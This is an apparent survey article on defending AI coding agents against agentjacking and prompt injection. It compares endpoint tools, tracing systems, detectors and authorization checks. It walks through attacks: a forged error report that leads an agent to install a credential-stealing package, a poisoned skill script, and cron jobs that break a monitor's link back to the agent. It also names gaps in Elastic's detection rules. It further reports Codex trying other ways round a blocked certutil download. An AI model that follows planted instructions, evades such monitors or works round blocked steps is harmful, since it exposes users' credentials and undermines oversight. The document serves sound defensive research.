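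Zenity says the SIEM would show an approved program contacting an approved MCP server, installing a package and making a web request, with no single event crossing a threshold. But SIEMs are designed to combine events, and an analyst could write a rule for this sequence. The rule would also match a lot of legitimate work, since an agent asked to fix a bug may well produce the same three events. The text of the false report would help an analyst tell an attack from a real bug fix, but only if the SIEM receives the agent's trace.

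### Missing records and missed alarms

Tenet's phrase "nothing malicious to detect" does not fit the end of the attack chain, because in a real attack the package would be malware written to steal credentials. Zerberos Blog states that agentjacking involves "no malware on disk", but npm saves a package to disk before running it. Although the developer's permissions cover starting the package, that does not mean the developer agreed to send the company's cloud keys to the attacker.

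The older tools do miss some of the evidence entirely. They don't record the wording of the false report unless the company collects traces. They may also miss the theft of secrets from environment variables, which are settings that a program receives from the program that started it. Developers often keep keys in them. A package can read its own environment variables from memory without opening a file, so software that logs programs, files and network connections may record no event for a detection rule to match.

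EDR can still record the package starting, reading credential files and connecting to an unfamiliar server, so detection depends on whether a rule treats these events as suspicious. Tenet's field test is weak evidence of whether existing rules do, because its package stole nothing, checked the sizes of files instead of copying them, and labelled its traffic as a security scan. Endpoint software that ignored it was arguably right to do so. The press reports also omit which endpoint products the organizations used and how they had configured them.

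Better evidence comes from Sophos, which has the opposite commercial interest because it sells endpoint protection. *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of Sophos data from Windows machines in June 2026. Programs started by coding agents set off many rules that Sophos had written for human intruders. Counted by number of machines, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the blocking rules' hits, and rules against suspicious ways of running code for 28.8%.

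In one case, a popular browser automation add-on used by Claude Code tried to decrypt credentials saved in the browser. In another, Codex tried to download a Python installer using certutil, a Windows utility that intruders often abuse. When Sophos' software blocked certutil, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another often-abused utility, which the software also blocked. Sophos remarks that this kind of persistence used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script. The browser activity was almost certainly harmless, and the installer came from Python's official site.

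Endpoint tools can therefore detect some of what agents do, and they sometimes block it. But Sophos does not identify any of its cases as a hijacked agent, so its data don't show how often these tools detect attacks like Tenet's. Sophos has also narrowed one old rule because agents kept triggering it with harmless commands, and the narrower rule may miss more attacks.

In a July 2026 case, several of Elastic's detection rules fired, but the analysts still could not tell what had happened. Elastic, which sells endpoint and SIEM software, examined activity on a developer's Mac where Claude Code was running with its approval prompts bypassed. Shell commands under Claude Code logged in to an application at a temporary public address and fetched spending figures. They also opened a tunnel that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet, then installed LaunchAgents, macOS settings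 that start programs automatically, to keep the connection alive after a restart.

Elastic concluded that the records could show somebody using Claude Code to manage a private dashboard remotely, or something more serious. The reputation of the websites involved did not settle the question, because both developers and criminals use free tunnel services, but the developer's original request might have. Elastic advises analysts to keep such alerts and write down both explanations instead of closing the case just because a trusted agent started the programs.

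### Detection rules for coding agents

Elastic publishes its detection rules, so anyone can check how they would apply to agentjacking. One rule, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, raises an alarm when an AI tool opens a credentials file, a browser's password database or certain other sensitive files. The rule identifies the tool by its process name, such as "claude", "cursor" or "codex". A package from npm would normally run under the name of Node.js, the program that executes JavaScript outside a browser. The rule counts Node.js as an AI tool only when its command line mentions the agent OpenClaw or one of its alternative names.

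The rule's list of files has gaps too. It includes files named "credentials", where Amazon's command-line tools store keys, but not the two configuration files whose sizes Tenet's package checked. On Linux, the rule can trigger when a program creates a listed file but not when it opens one.

A second rule, Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025), flags connections from AI tools to unfamiliar websites, but only on macOS. One published version exempts sentry.io and the npm registry, so fetching the false report and downloading the package would not trigger it. The exemptions are reasonable, since coding agents have everyday reasons to contact both. The attacker's server would not be exempt, but the package would make that connection, and the rule flags connections made by the AI tool.

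Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* covers agents started with approval prompts switched off. Switching off the prompts makes a successful attack more dangerous, but it is not a sign of an attack.

The rule best suited to agentjacking tracks the agent's descendants, meaning the programs it starts, the programs those start, and so on. The rule, which Elastic (2026) last updated on 25 November, gathers alerts from Elastic's endpoint software and checks whether a known coding agent is an ancestor of the program involved. A package counts even if the agent opened a shell that then started Node.js. If two or more different detections share the same agent as an ancestor, the rule raises a critical-severity alert and lists prompt injection as a possible cause.

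This rule also has limits. It runs every five minutes on the previous nine minutes of data, so it cannot combine two alerts more than nine minutes apart. It recognizes only the agents on its list, and companies may run agents their security staff don't know about. Tenet, which sells a product that finds such agents, says companies have up to five times as many as their security teams realize, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Most importantly, the rule depends on other detections. A package that read keys from memory and sent them out in a single web request might set off one alert or none. Elastic has a separate rule named "Credential Access via GenAI Tool Descendant", but the combined rule doesn't count its alerts, presumably because that rule raises an alarm by itself.

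There appears to be no independent test of these rules against a hijacked agent. A useful test would have a misled agent run a package that really copies credentials, on machines with current endpoint software, and count the alarms. Until someone does this, the claim that EDR misses agentjacking rests on Tenet's argument and a harmless package, while the claim that EDR would catch it rests on rules that fire mostly during ordinary work. Existing tools are also changing. pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* explains that Microsoft Defender, an established endpoint product, can now inspect prompts, tool calls and results, though only for Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

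### Telling the agent from the developer

Even a log that records a harmful action may attribute it to the wrong party. Zenity notes that coding agents act under the developer's identity, so every file they read and code change they make appears as the developer's work. Valenzuela argues that the checks organizations usually run on a request have the same problem, since the user can be valid, the device trusted and the network address normal while the agent is working for an attacker. In his demonstration, an agent summarizes a vendor's contract in which an attacker has hidden instructions to collect credentials and post them to a web address. The user gets a normal summary, and the security team gets no alert.

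The problem is smaller on the developer's own machine than these accounts suggest. Elastic's descendant rule works because endpoint software records which program started which, and a command typed by the developer has different ancestors from one issued by Claude Code. But the recorded link to the agent can break. In the July case, a tunnelling program first ran under a shell and later also under launchd, the part of macOS that starts background services. An analyst who saw only the later activity would find no coding agent among its ancestors.

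Outside services such as GitHub, Sentry and cloud providers do not have these records. They receive a token and a network address, both of which may belong to the developer. If agents had their own accounts, the services' logs could show which actions came from an agent, but not whether the agent was doing what its user wanted. In agentjacking, the same agent sends the same request to Sentry whether the report it gets back is real or forged.

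The limits of existing tools matter most after an attack. Zenity reports that 47% of security and IT professionals have experienced a security incident involving an AI agent, but it doesn't name the survey. It adds that these incidents were discovered largely through existing tools, which counts against its own argument that such tools have a blind spot. Most of those affected could not reconstruct what had happened, because their logs did not contain the agent's decisions or what led to them. If Zenity is right, existing tools are better at detecting these incidents than at explaining them.

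### Attacks without a new program, and agents on a provider's servers

Agentjacking leaves traces on a laptop because it ends by running a new program, but other trust-based attacks don't need to. Park describes an agent that sorts support tickets and can use a company's database. In one scenario, text in a ticket leads the agent to copy authentication tokens from the database into a public comment thread. In another, the agent encrypts every customer's email address with the database's own encryption function, using a key that only the attacker has. The attacker puts no file on disk and starts no process, so EDR has none of its usual evidence.

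Park argues that access rules do not help either, because they control which tables an agent may use but not which rows. Some databases can restrict access by row, including PostgreSQL, which Park uses in his examples, so part of this gap comes from configuration. He also expects the audit log to show only routine operations, which seems too pessimistic for the encryption attack. A database that logs its commands would record either a single command that rewrites every address in the customer table or a long run of smaller ones, and few support tickets call for either. Someone would still need a rule to flag this activity, and the copied tokens would be harder to notice.

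When the agent runs on a provider's servers, the customer may have no record to search. Suppose Valenzuela's contract-reading agent is a hosted service. It reads the contract, collects any credentials in its context and sends them to the attacker, all from the provider's computers. The customer's EDR has no machine to monitor, and the firewall and DLP have no traffic to inspect because the outgoing request never crosses the customer's network. If the agent also fetched data from the customer's systems, their logs would show a valid token and the provider's network address, as they would for any other task.

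Tenet's claim that no control sees the attack would be almost literally true of this customer's tools. The provider could still record every step, so the customer's ability to investigate depends on which logs the provider shares. Some providers also let outside products check an agent's actions. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* describes such an arrangement with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building custom agents. Before an agent uses a tool, CrowdStrike's product receives the tool's name and inputs, compares them with the customer's policy and returns a decision to allow or block the call. This works only because Microsoft built a connection for it, and customers of a service without such a connection cannot add one.

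## The case for monitoring the agent itself

Older security tools rarely record the text that led an agent to act, so supporters of runtime monitoring want to record what an agent reads as well as what it does. Software or an analyst can then check the agent's actions against the user's request or the agent's past behaviour. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can determine from system logs alone whether an action was authorized, because the logs seldom show why the agent chose it.

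Supporters of monitoring the agent itself include university researchers and vendors such as Tenet and Zenity. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can write enough rules in advance to cover every attack on an agent. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) argues that a deployed agent usually serves a narrow purpose, so software can learn what its legitimate runs have in common. For example, if users never ask their email assistant to forward a message and then delete it, that sequence would suggest an attacker is hiding their tracks. This reasoning suits an email assistant better than a coding agent, whose tasks vary much more.

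### The agent's own trace

Traces are easier to collect and search if every agent writes them in the same format. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how a request passes through software. It divides a trace into spans, one for each operation, with identifiers that show which operation started which. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, apply the standard to agents. Their software wraps the agent's functions so that each call produces one record when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. It saves:

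- the agent's function calls, with a summary of their inputs and results
- the prompts sent to the model, its replies, and any reasoning that the model's provider exposes
- requests to websites, databases and other outside systems

AgentTrace can export all of this as OpenTelemetry spans, which many companies' monitoring systems already accept. After an attack like agentjacking, an analyst could search for the false error report and find the command that followed it. AlSayyad and colleagues did not test whether their records help detect attacks.

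A trace shows what came before an action, but not whether it justified the action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from information that merely influences it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it, as the forged recommendation did in the GitHub attack.

Wang and colleagues also reviewed 71 works on the subject and found that few reported traces that reveal later tampering. For example, malware running with a developer's permissions could edit the trace file that Claude Code keeps on the same machine.

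The trace also stops at the tool call, which can hide an attack, as *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) shows. In its example, an agent checks the references in a bibliography using a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular type of task. An attacker has added an instruction to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then performs the expected check. The agent's trace shows only one command, which finished successfully.

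### Records from the operating system

Software must make a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, start a program or connect to a server. AgentSpy runs an agent in a virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. In the bibliography example, these records show a program opening the private key and then connecting to an outside server. The records do not depend on the agent's account of what it did, so a script cannot conceal the theft by printing a harmless result.

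AgentSpy then applies fixed rules to the calls. It raises an alarm if a program reads credentials, changes files outside the agent's working folder, runs software from an untrusted location, gains extra privileges, or contacts a server not on the task's list of permitted servers. In agentjacking, the package's connection to the attacker's server would break the network rule even if the package had read the secrets from memory.

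Bühler and colleagues tested the rules with five malicious scripts, which stole data, destroyed data, disabled a service, installed malware and planted a backdoor. They ran Codex on each task five times with the instruction that triggers the script and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 attacks. It raised no alarms in the other 32 runs, where no attack took place.

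All four misses involved the backdoor. Its script adds the attacker's server to the places where Git, a version-control program, can send the project. The change stays inside the working folder and does no harm until someone sends code to that server. The setting probably helps explain the lack of false alarms, because each run had one known task in a fresh virtual machine. On ordinary Windows machines, harmless activity by coding agents set off many of Sophos' rules.

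System calls show what happened but not why. An agent writing a data analysis script can make the same calls as one writing malware. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, add the missing context using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. AgentSight collects the system calls along with the agent's conversation with its model, which it reads just before encryption and just after decryption. It then uses three clues to link a model's reply to the events that followed:

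- **Ancestry:** the program making the call descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the call comes within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
- **Matching text:** a filename, web address or command in the reply reappears in the call.

A second language model reads the combined record and estimates whether it shows an attack. In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a program whose README led to a web page with hidden instructions. The instructions disguised a data theft as a build step, and the agent sent a system file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model rated the run as a likely attack because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. One test with a blatant theft is not enough to estimate an error rate. Monitoring slowed Claude Code by only 2.9% on average across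 three programming tasks.

### How the link to the agent gets lost

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe an attack that defeats this kind of linking. It uses cron, the standard Linux program for running jobs on a schedule:

1. An attacker gets an agent to install an hourly job. The agent writes a script and adds an entry for it to cron's schedule.
2. The agent finishes its work and exits.
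3. An hour later, cron reads the schedule and starts the script.
4. The script connects to the attacker's computer and gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

The agent's trace covers the installation but not the connection. A system monitor can record the connection, but cron started the script, so the agent is not among the script's ancestor processes. The delay before the connection is also far longer than AgentSight's time window. Bao and colleagues did not run AgentSight on this attack, but its published design implies that it would not link the connection to the agent. Elastic's descendant rule would have similar trouble because it also relies on process ancestry.

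AgentLoupe preserves the link between an agent and later activity by labeling files and network connections as well as programs. When the agent sends a new prompt to its model, AgentLoupe gives the agent a numbered label. Programs that the agent starts inherit the label, and so does any file they write. Any other program that later opens or runs one of those files also receives the label. In the cron attack, the label passes from the agent to the script, and from the script to the shell that opens the connection. An analyst can then trace the connection back to the model exchange that produced the script.

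The method also works across sessions of an agent. In a second test, one session wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. A later session followed the instruction while handling an ordinary request. The method connected the two sessions through the label on the file.

AgentLoupe slowed three programming tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Its labels can spread too far, since a file that an agent once touched may affect many unrelated programs. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and recording its connection to the old one. They have not measured how often labels spread too far or miss a real connection.

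In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) are more worried about false links, which can attribute one agent's actions to another. ExecWeave keeps the agent's trace separate from the operating system's records and looks for matches between them. When the trace contains a command, ExecWeave searches for compatible programs that started within the next three seconds, or less if the tool call finishes or another command follows. It creates a link only if it finds exactly one such program, and marks the link as inferred.

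This caution does not rule out mistakes. When Wong and Chen removed the right program from the records and left one similar program in place, ExecWeave could link the command to the similar one. Missing records can also happen in practice, because the version of ExecWeave that works on Linux, macOS and Windows only checks for running programs at intervals. It detected 18 of 30 programs that ran for about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none when it checked every half second.

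This version also made three test workloads with many files and short programs take 62% to 409% longer. Wong and Chen suggest replacing guesses with identifiers, such as those in OpenTelemetry, that pass from the agent to its tools and the programs they start. All the software along the way would have to support these identifiers. Wong and Chen also point out that detailed records can contain source code, passwords and private messages, so a company must protect the records as carefully as the systems they describe.

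### Classifiers that scan incoming text

Good records make an investigation possible, but stopping an attack requires acting while the agent is running. An input classifier checks a tool's result before the agent's model reads it, which is where Sentry suggested placing a filter. The classifier estimates how likely the result is to contain a planted instruction. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the harness can remove the suspicious passage or withhold the whole result.

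Sequeira and Iqbal describe two versions of this approach. PromptArmor uses a separate language model to find malicious passages. Attention Tracker examines a model's attention weights as the model processes the text. These weights determine how strongly each earlier piece of text affects what the model produces next, and a planted instruction can disturb their usual pattern.

If a classifier removes an instruction before it reaches the model, the instruction cannot affect any later step. But the classifier has to classify the text before anyone knows what the agent will do with it, and a forged author's name contains no instruction to detect.

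### Models that judge the agent's actions

A model judge is another language model that checks the agent's proposed tool call before the harness carries it out. The harness gives the judge the user's request, the proposed call and some of what happened before it. If the judge decides that the call does not serve the request, the harness blocks it. This check resembles the test of action alignment in Siu and colleagues' framework, with a language model in place of the ideal oracle.

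Sequeira and Iqbal tested a judge on recorded runs from seven agents that handled areas such as banking, travel and GitHub projects. The set contained 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 in which an injection had succeeded. Their results depended heavily on the judge's model and instructions:

| Judge | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-35B, tuned instructions | 98.0% | 95.4% |
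| Qwen 3.5-35B, basic instructions | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, basic instructions | 70.5% | 81.6% |

Sequeira and Iqbal advise against using the judge as the only defence, even with the tuned instructions. A judge may have to read the attacker's text to decide whether a value is legitimate, and that text can mislead the judge as well as the agent. Each decision also took 1.2 seconds on average, which adds up in a run with many tool calls.

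### Detectors that learn from earlier runs

A detector can also compare a run with earlier ones. TraceAegis does this using a log of tool calls from a gateway, a program that all the agent's calls pass through. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments.

TraceAegis first works out the order in which the agent usually calls its tools. The agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then queries one or more departments. The order of the departments can vary, so TraceAegis splits a visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry into two sequences, one for each department. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For example, if patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule links both symptoms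 to that department.

A new run has to pass two checks. TraceAegis first looks for sequences that never occurred in the earlier runs, such as a department query before the symptom lookup. If the order has occurred before, it checks the content against the rules. A run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second.

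Liu and colleagues built a test from this agent and another that submits purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Using the model GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis caught 97.0% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The same model without TraceAegis's rules caught 77.7% and 49.0%. The published figures for the clinic imply about 23 false alarms among roughly 300 normal runs.

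TraceAegis was also tested on a technology company's system for finding software vulnerabilities, which normally works through five stages in order. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted disruptions of this kind.

These agents follow a fairly fixed procedure, so departures are easy to recognize, but a coding agent may read files, run tests and install packages in almost any order. TraceAegis also never discards a sequence it has learned, so if the normal examples included an attack, it would keep accepting that attack until someone rebuilt the profile.

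*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how well attacks can be detected from the pattern of tool calls without their content. The main data set contained 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions across 80 tasks. Unlike TraceAegis, Zavrak's detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as normal sessions. Some received only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths. Others also received the text of the inputs and responses, converted into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.

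Zavrak scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Metadata alone scored 0.64, while the best detector that used content scored 0.975. That detector caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. The attacks mostly changed what the tools received and returned, not which tools the agent called, so the sequence of calls was little help in detecting them.

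Zavrak obtained the metadata score of 0.64 by testing the detectors on tasks they had not encountered in training. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the score rose to 0.898, because the detector had learned to recognize the tasks instead of the attacks. The high score for content may be somewhat inflated. All the attacked sessions came from a single model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so a detector could partly rely on that model's writing style. On a second data set with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784.

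Attacks that changed only a tool's input were the hardest to catch. A neural network that used content detected 86.9% of sessions in which the attacker altered both inputs and responses, but only 36.8% of the 57 sessions in which the attacker altered inputs alone. Replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes the meaning of a call. Zavrak's detectors also need the complete session, so they can help an investigator afterwards but cannot stop a harmful call.

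### MindGuard and the model's internal data

Tool calls show a decision only after the model has made it. *MindGuard* (2025) describes a detector that uses the model's attention weights to estimate which parts of its context influenced the decision. The detector builds a graph of these influences and looks for tool descriptions that affected a decision they should not have. It is designed to catch tool poisoning, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a tool's description. The agent may follow these instructions even if it never calls that tool.

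According to Zavrak, MindGuard achieved an average precision of 94% to 99%. Average precision summarizes how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases across all thresholds. The main obstacle to using MindGuard is that it needs access to the model's attention weights while the agent runs. A company that hosts an open-weight model can collect them, but customers who use a model through a provider's interface usually cannot, so the provider would have to run the detector for them.

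### How Agent-Sentry checks a tool call

Agent-Sentry tries to get similar information without looking inside the model, by recording where every value in a tool call came from. It distinguishes tools that retrieve information from tools that take action, such as sending an email or making a payment. It labels each retrieval tool as trusted or untrusted. For example, an email program's contact list is trusted, but incoming messages are not, because strangers can write them.

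For each argument (an input to a tool), Agent-Sentry records the value, its source, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The sources form a provenance graph that connects the user's request, the retrieved data and the later actions. Before the harness carries out an action, Agent-Sentry applies up to three checks.

**A classifier** uses 17 features of the run, including the order of the calls and the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. It estimates the probability p that the call is malicious:

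- If p < 0.33, Agent-Sentry allows the call.
- If 0.33 ≤ p < 0.66, the call goes to the next check.
- If p ≥ 0.66, Agent-Sentry blocks the call.

An allowlist contains values from earlier harmless runs, such as familiar recipients and account numbers. Agent-Sentry allows a call if its sensitive values are familiar and come from trusted sources. Otherwise, it sends the call to the last check.

**A model judge** compares the call with the user's request and makes the final decision. It also receives short excerpts, marked as data, of any untrusted text that supplied a value.

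Sequeira and Iqbal illustrate the process with a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file called bills.txt. The agent reads the file and proposes a payment to the account number in it. Agent-Sentry records the file as the source of that number. The classifier cannot distinguish an ordinary bill from an attack here, because in both cases the account number typically comes from an untrusted file. The allowlist cannot resolve the ambiguity either, because the number is new.

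The judge then checks the request and the relevant part of the file. The user asked the agent to pay this bill, and the number appears among the bill's ordinary details, so the judge allows the payment. If the number appeared in an added instruction to use a different account, the judge should block the payment. If an attacker replaced the whole file with a convincing false invoice, however, the request, the source and the proposed call would all look legitimate. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their judge would not reliably stop the payment in that case.

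Recording where a value came from is more useful when a familiar value appears in the wrong task. In another example, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and a planted instruction tells it to email someone named Lily. Lily's address is on the allowlist because other users have written to her. But in this run the address came from untrusted text, so the call goes to the judge, which blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

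Sequeira and Iqbal trained Agent-Sentry on part of the same set of 5,380 runs they used to test the judge alone. On the rest, it allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. Only 3.1% of the agents' actions reached the judge, which kept the average delay below a tenth of a second per run.

Agent-Sentry performed worse on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two existing benchmarks for attacks on agents. Without training on those tasks, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. A version with hand-written patterns instead of a trained classifier blocked 95.0% and allowed 79.1%. The paper's headline figures of 94.3% and 95.1% come from fitting that version to the same runs used to test it, so they are a poor guide to performance on new tasks.

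Sequeira and Iqbal attribute much of the decline to how users phrase requests in the original benchmarks, where they leave every important detail to a document, as in the request to pay a bill. Users in the newer data often state at least one detail themselves, which Sequeira and Iqbal consider more realistic. However, developers commonly leave the details to a document when they use coding agents. A developer who asks an agent to fix an unresolved Sentry issue does not specify a command, so the command may legitimately come from an outside report.

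Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's model to report the source of each value. The software compares these reports with the retrieved text and can catch, for instance, a value that the model attributes to the user but that appears in an email. Sequeira and Iqbal say these checks reduce the problem without removing it. They also exclude attacks that change only the agent's final answer, because there is no tool call to block.

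### Where each effect of an attack would appear

| Effect of the attack | Agent's own trace | Operating-system records | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unusual tool**, such as an email during a calendar task | The tool's name and its place in the sequence | Only if the tool starts a program, changes a file or opens a connection on the monitored machine | The call and the sources of its arguments |
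| **Unusual destination**, such as an unfamiliar server | The address, if the agent supplied it, but not one chosen by a script it launched | The connection, if it starts on the monitored machine | The source of the address, if it was an argument |
| **Wrong argument to a usual tool**, such as an attacker's account number in a payment | The value, with nothing to mark it as wrong | Usually only a normal connection to the usual service | The source of the value, but not whether that source is truthful |
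| **False conclusion in a report**, such as a harmful code change described as safe | The conclusion and the data behind it, which someone would have to check | At most, a file being read or written | No entry for the conclusion, unless the agent uses it in a later tool call |

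## The case for stricter authorization

Supporters of stricter authorization would rather deny agents permission for harmful actions, whether or not they have been misled, than rely on monitoring to recognize misled agents by their behaviour. They think access control still works but that organizations apply it too coarsely. Organizations give an agent permissions for as long as its token lasts. Supporters argue that they should instead give permissions for one task and one purpose, and only for as long as the task takes.

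Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth scope such as "files.read" lets an agent read files without specifying which documents the task concerns, who may receive their contents, or when the task ends. A user who types "summarize and send the report" states a goal and leaves the model to work out the steps, but sets no limit that software could enforce. Surapani and colleagues propose an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the operations, objects, recipients and time window that a task permits, and of how far the agent may delegate it.

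Existing standards and products provide some of this stricter authorization. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a client request permission for a specific transaction instead of a general scope. Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud identity systems can restrict which tools or services an agent uses. But these cloud systems do not record which user's task justifies a given call, or check whether the call is safe given what the agent has already read.

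Time limits on tokens are a poor substitute for time limits on tasks. A token can stay valid after the agent has finished the task. It can also expire partway through, forcing the agent to get a new one without any record of why it needed the first.

### The invoice example

Surapani and colleagues trace how a permission can grow in the course of a task:

1. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
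2. The agent reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text requests something else, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the limit that the task is read-only.
5. The finance agent calls a tool with a valid credential, and the tool makes the payment.
6. The payment service confirms the caller's identity. It has no way to determine that an email caused the request, or that the user wanted only a summary.

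The check in step 6 is correct given the information available to the service. But if the first agent had passed on the read-only limit, the finance agent's credential would have allowed only reading, and the service would have rejected the payment even without any information about the email. The main attraction of stricter authorization is that the limit holds even if nobody detects the attack.

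Stricter authorization helps less if the user asked the agent to pay invoices. The credential must then permit payments, so it would also let the agent pay a forged invoice. A tighter credential could still cap the amount or restrict payments to known suppliers.

A limit can also disappear without a second agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records both the content and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks this credential correctly and would deliver the summary to Bob too. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as a formula. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls let the agent do, and α translates these effects into the policy's own terms. The system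 preserves the policy if:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

In other words, the controls must not allow anything that the policy forbids. Delivery to Bob violates this condition although every individual check worked.

Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for an authorization check, from a filter beside the model to the service that carries out the action. A check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one near the resource is harder to bypass but often has only the credential to evaluate. For instance, a sandbox can stop a command that deletes the disk but cannot determine whether the user wanted an email sent. Three recent designs place their checks between the agent and its tools, where software can have information about the task and still stop the call.

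### Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee et al., 2026) describes an office assistant with standing access to calendars, email and internal messages. Alice wants it to find free meeting slots using only her calendar. The assistant reads the calendar, searches her email for context, infers a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. Her company's permissions allow each call, but the sequence goes well beyond what Alice authorized. The paper calls this authorization drift.

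Their checker, RAC, carries the original permission from step to step:

1. Each session starts with a grant, which lists the permitted actions, resources and purposes, along with any conditions. Alice's grant covers reading her calendar and working out free slots, and it forbids contacting anyone.
2. Before each tool call, RAC builds its own description of the call from the login session, the tool's registered definition and the actual arguments. It disregards the model's explanation of why the call is necessary.
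3. If the call relies on an earlier result, RAC finds the accepted step that produced that result and checks a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, to confirm that nobody has changed it.
4. RAC compares the call with the permission left over from that step and blocks the call if it exceeds this permission in any respect.
5. If the call passes, RAC records the step and the permission that remains. Blocked steps leave nothing for later calls to build on.

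R is the set of resources the agent can use before a step, and C is the set that the step's profile allows afterwards. The new set is R ∩ C, so the agent's permissions can shrink but never grow. In Alice's case, RAC blocks the first email search. It would do so even if a planted calendar entry named the email thread to read, because mentioning a resource does not grant permission to use it.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAC on 1,248 workflows, of which 1,008 contained a violation.

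| Check | Violations missed, out of 1,008 |
|---|---|
| No check on the workflow | 1,008 |
| Initial permission only | 841 |
| List of approved tools | 789 |
| History of permitted resources | 624 |
| Approved tools and resource history together | 509 |
| RAC | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues wrote the workflows, the grants and the rules that define a violation. RAC implements those rules, so the zero mainly shows that the software follows its specification. The 509 misses are more informative because they show that a checker limited to tools and resources overlooks changes of purpose, broken conditions and improper delegation. The miss rate in practice is unknown because the researchers also chose the mix of violations.

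In a second test, a language model with no information about RAC wrote 300 plans. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 violations it reached (92.8%), while the best simpler check blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%). Neither blocked a legitimate call. Zhang and colleagues scored only decisions that followed from explicit facts about the tool calls, not ones that depended on interpreting free text. This makes the scores more reliable but excludes many of the cases in which a misled agent would be hardest to judge.

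RAC is fast, taking under 0.4 milliseconds per step in 99% of cases, but the current version lets each step build on only one earlier step. It would therefore block a summary that combines two reports, even when the user has authorized the agent to read both. An agent that opened each invoice with a separate call could run into the same restriction. RAC also assumes the first grant is correct. It does not derive the grant from the user's words or check that it is as narrow as it could be.

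### AIRGuard

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang et al., 2026) builds on the principle that content may inform an agent but never authorize a side effect, such as sending a message, running a program or changing a file. Only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize one. For example, if a project's documentation describes a web address as an "audit" endpoint, the agent may use that description in its reasoning, but the description does not authorize it to send reports there.

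Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish evidence from authority. If the user has permitted a message to the partner's contact, a trusted directory can supply evidence that the contact is Alice. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would be a new disclosure, and somebody entitled to approve disclosures has to agree to it.

Before a tool call runs, AIRGuard identifies the kind of action, its target, its expected effect, and the resource that most directly influenced the agent's choice. It compares these with a record of who granted authority, to which agent, for which actions and targets, and until when. A web page or tool result cannot grant authority. Authority for a single step can be narrower than for the whole task, but not wider.

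AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions, for example by inspecting a script to see whether it reads credentials. When the estimated risk is high, it can ask the user for approval, run the action in a sandbox or block it. It does not permit an unauthorized action just because the estimated risk is low. AIRGuard also keeps a history of the session, so it can respond to combinations of actions, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

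Qin and colleagues used two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 50 harmless tasks and 91 attacks delivered through skills and their helper files. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as finance, law and software. Half of its malicious tasks are direct requests for harm, so only the other half resemble trust-based attacks.

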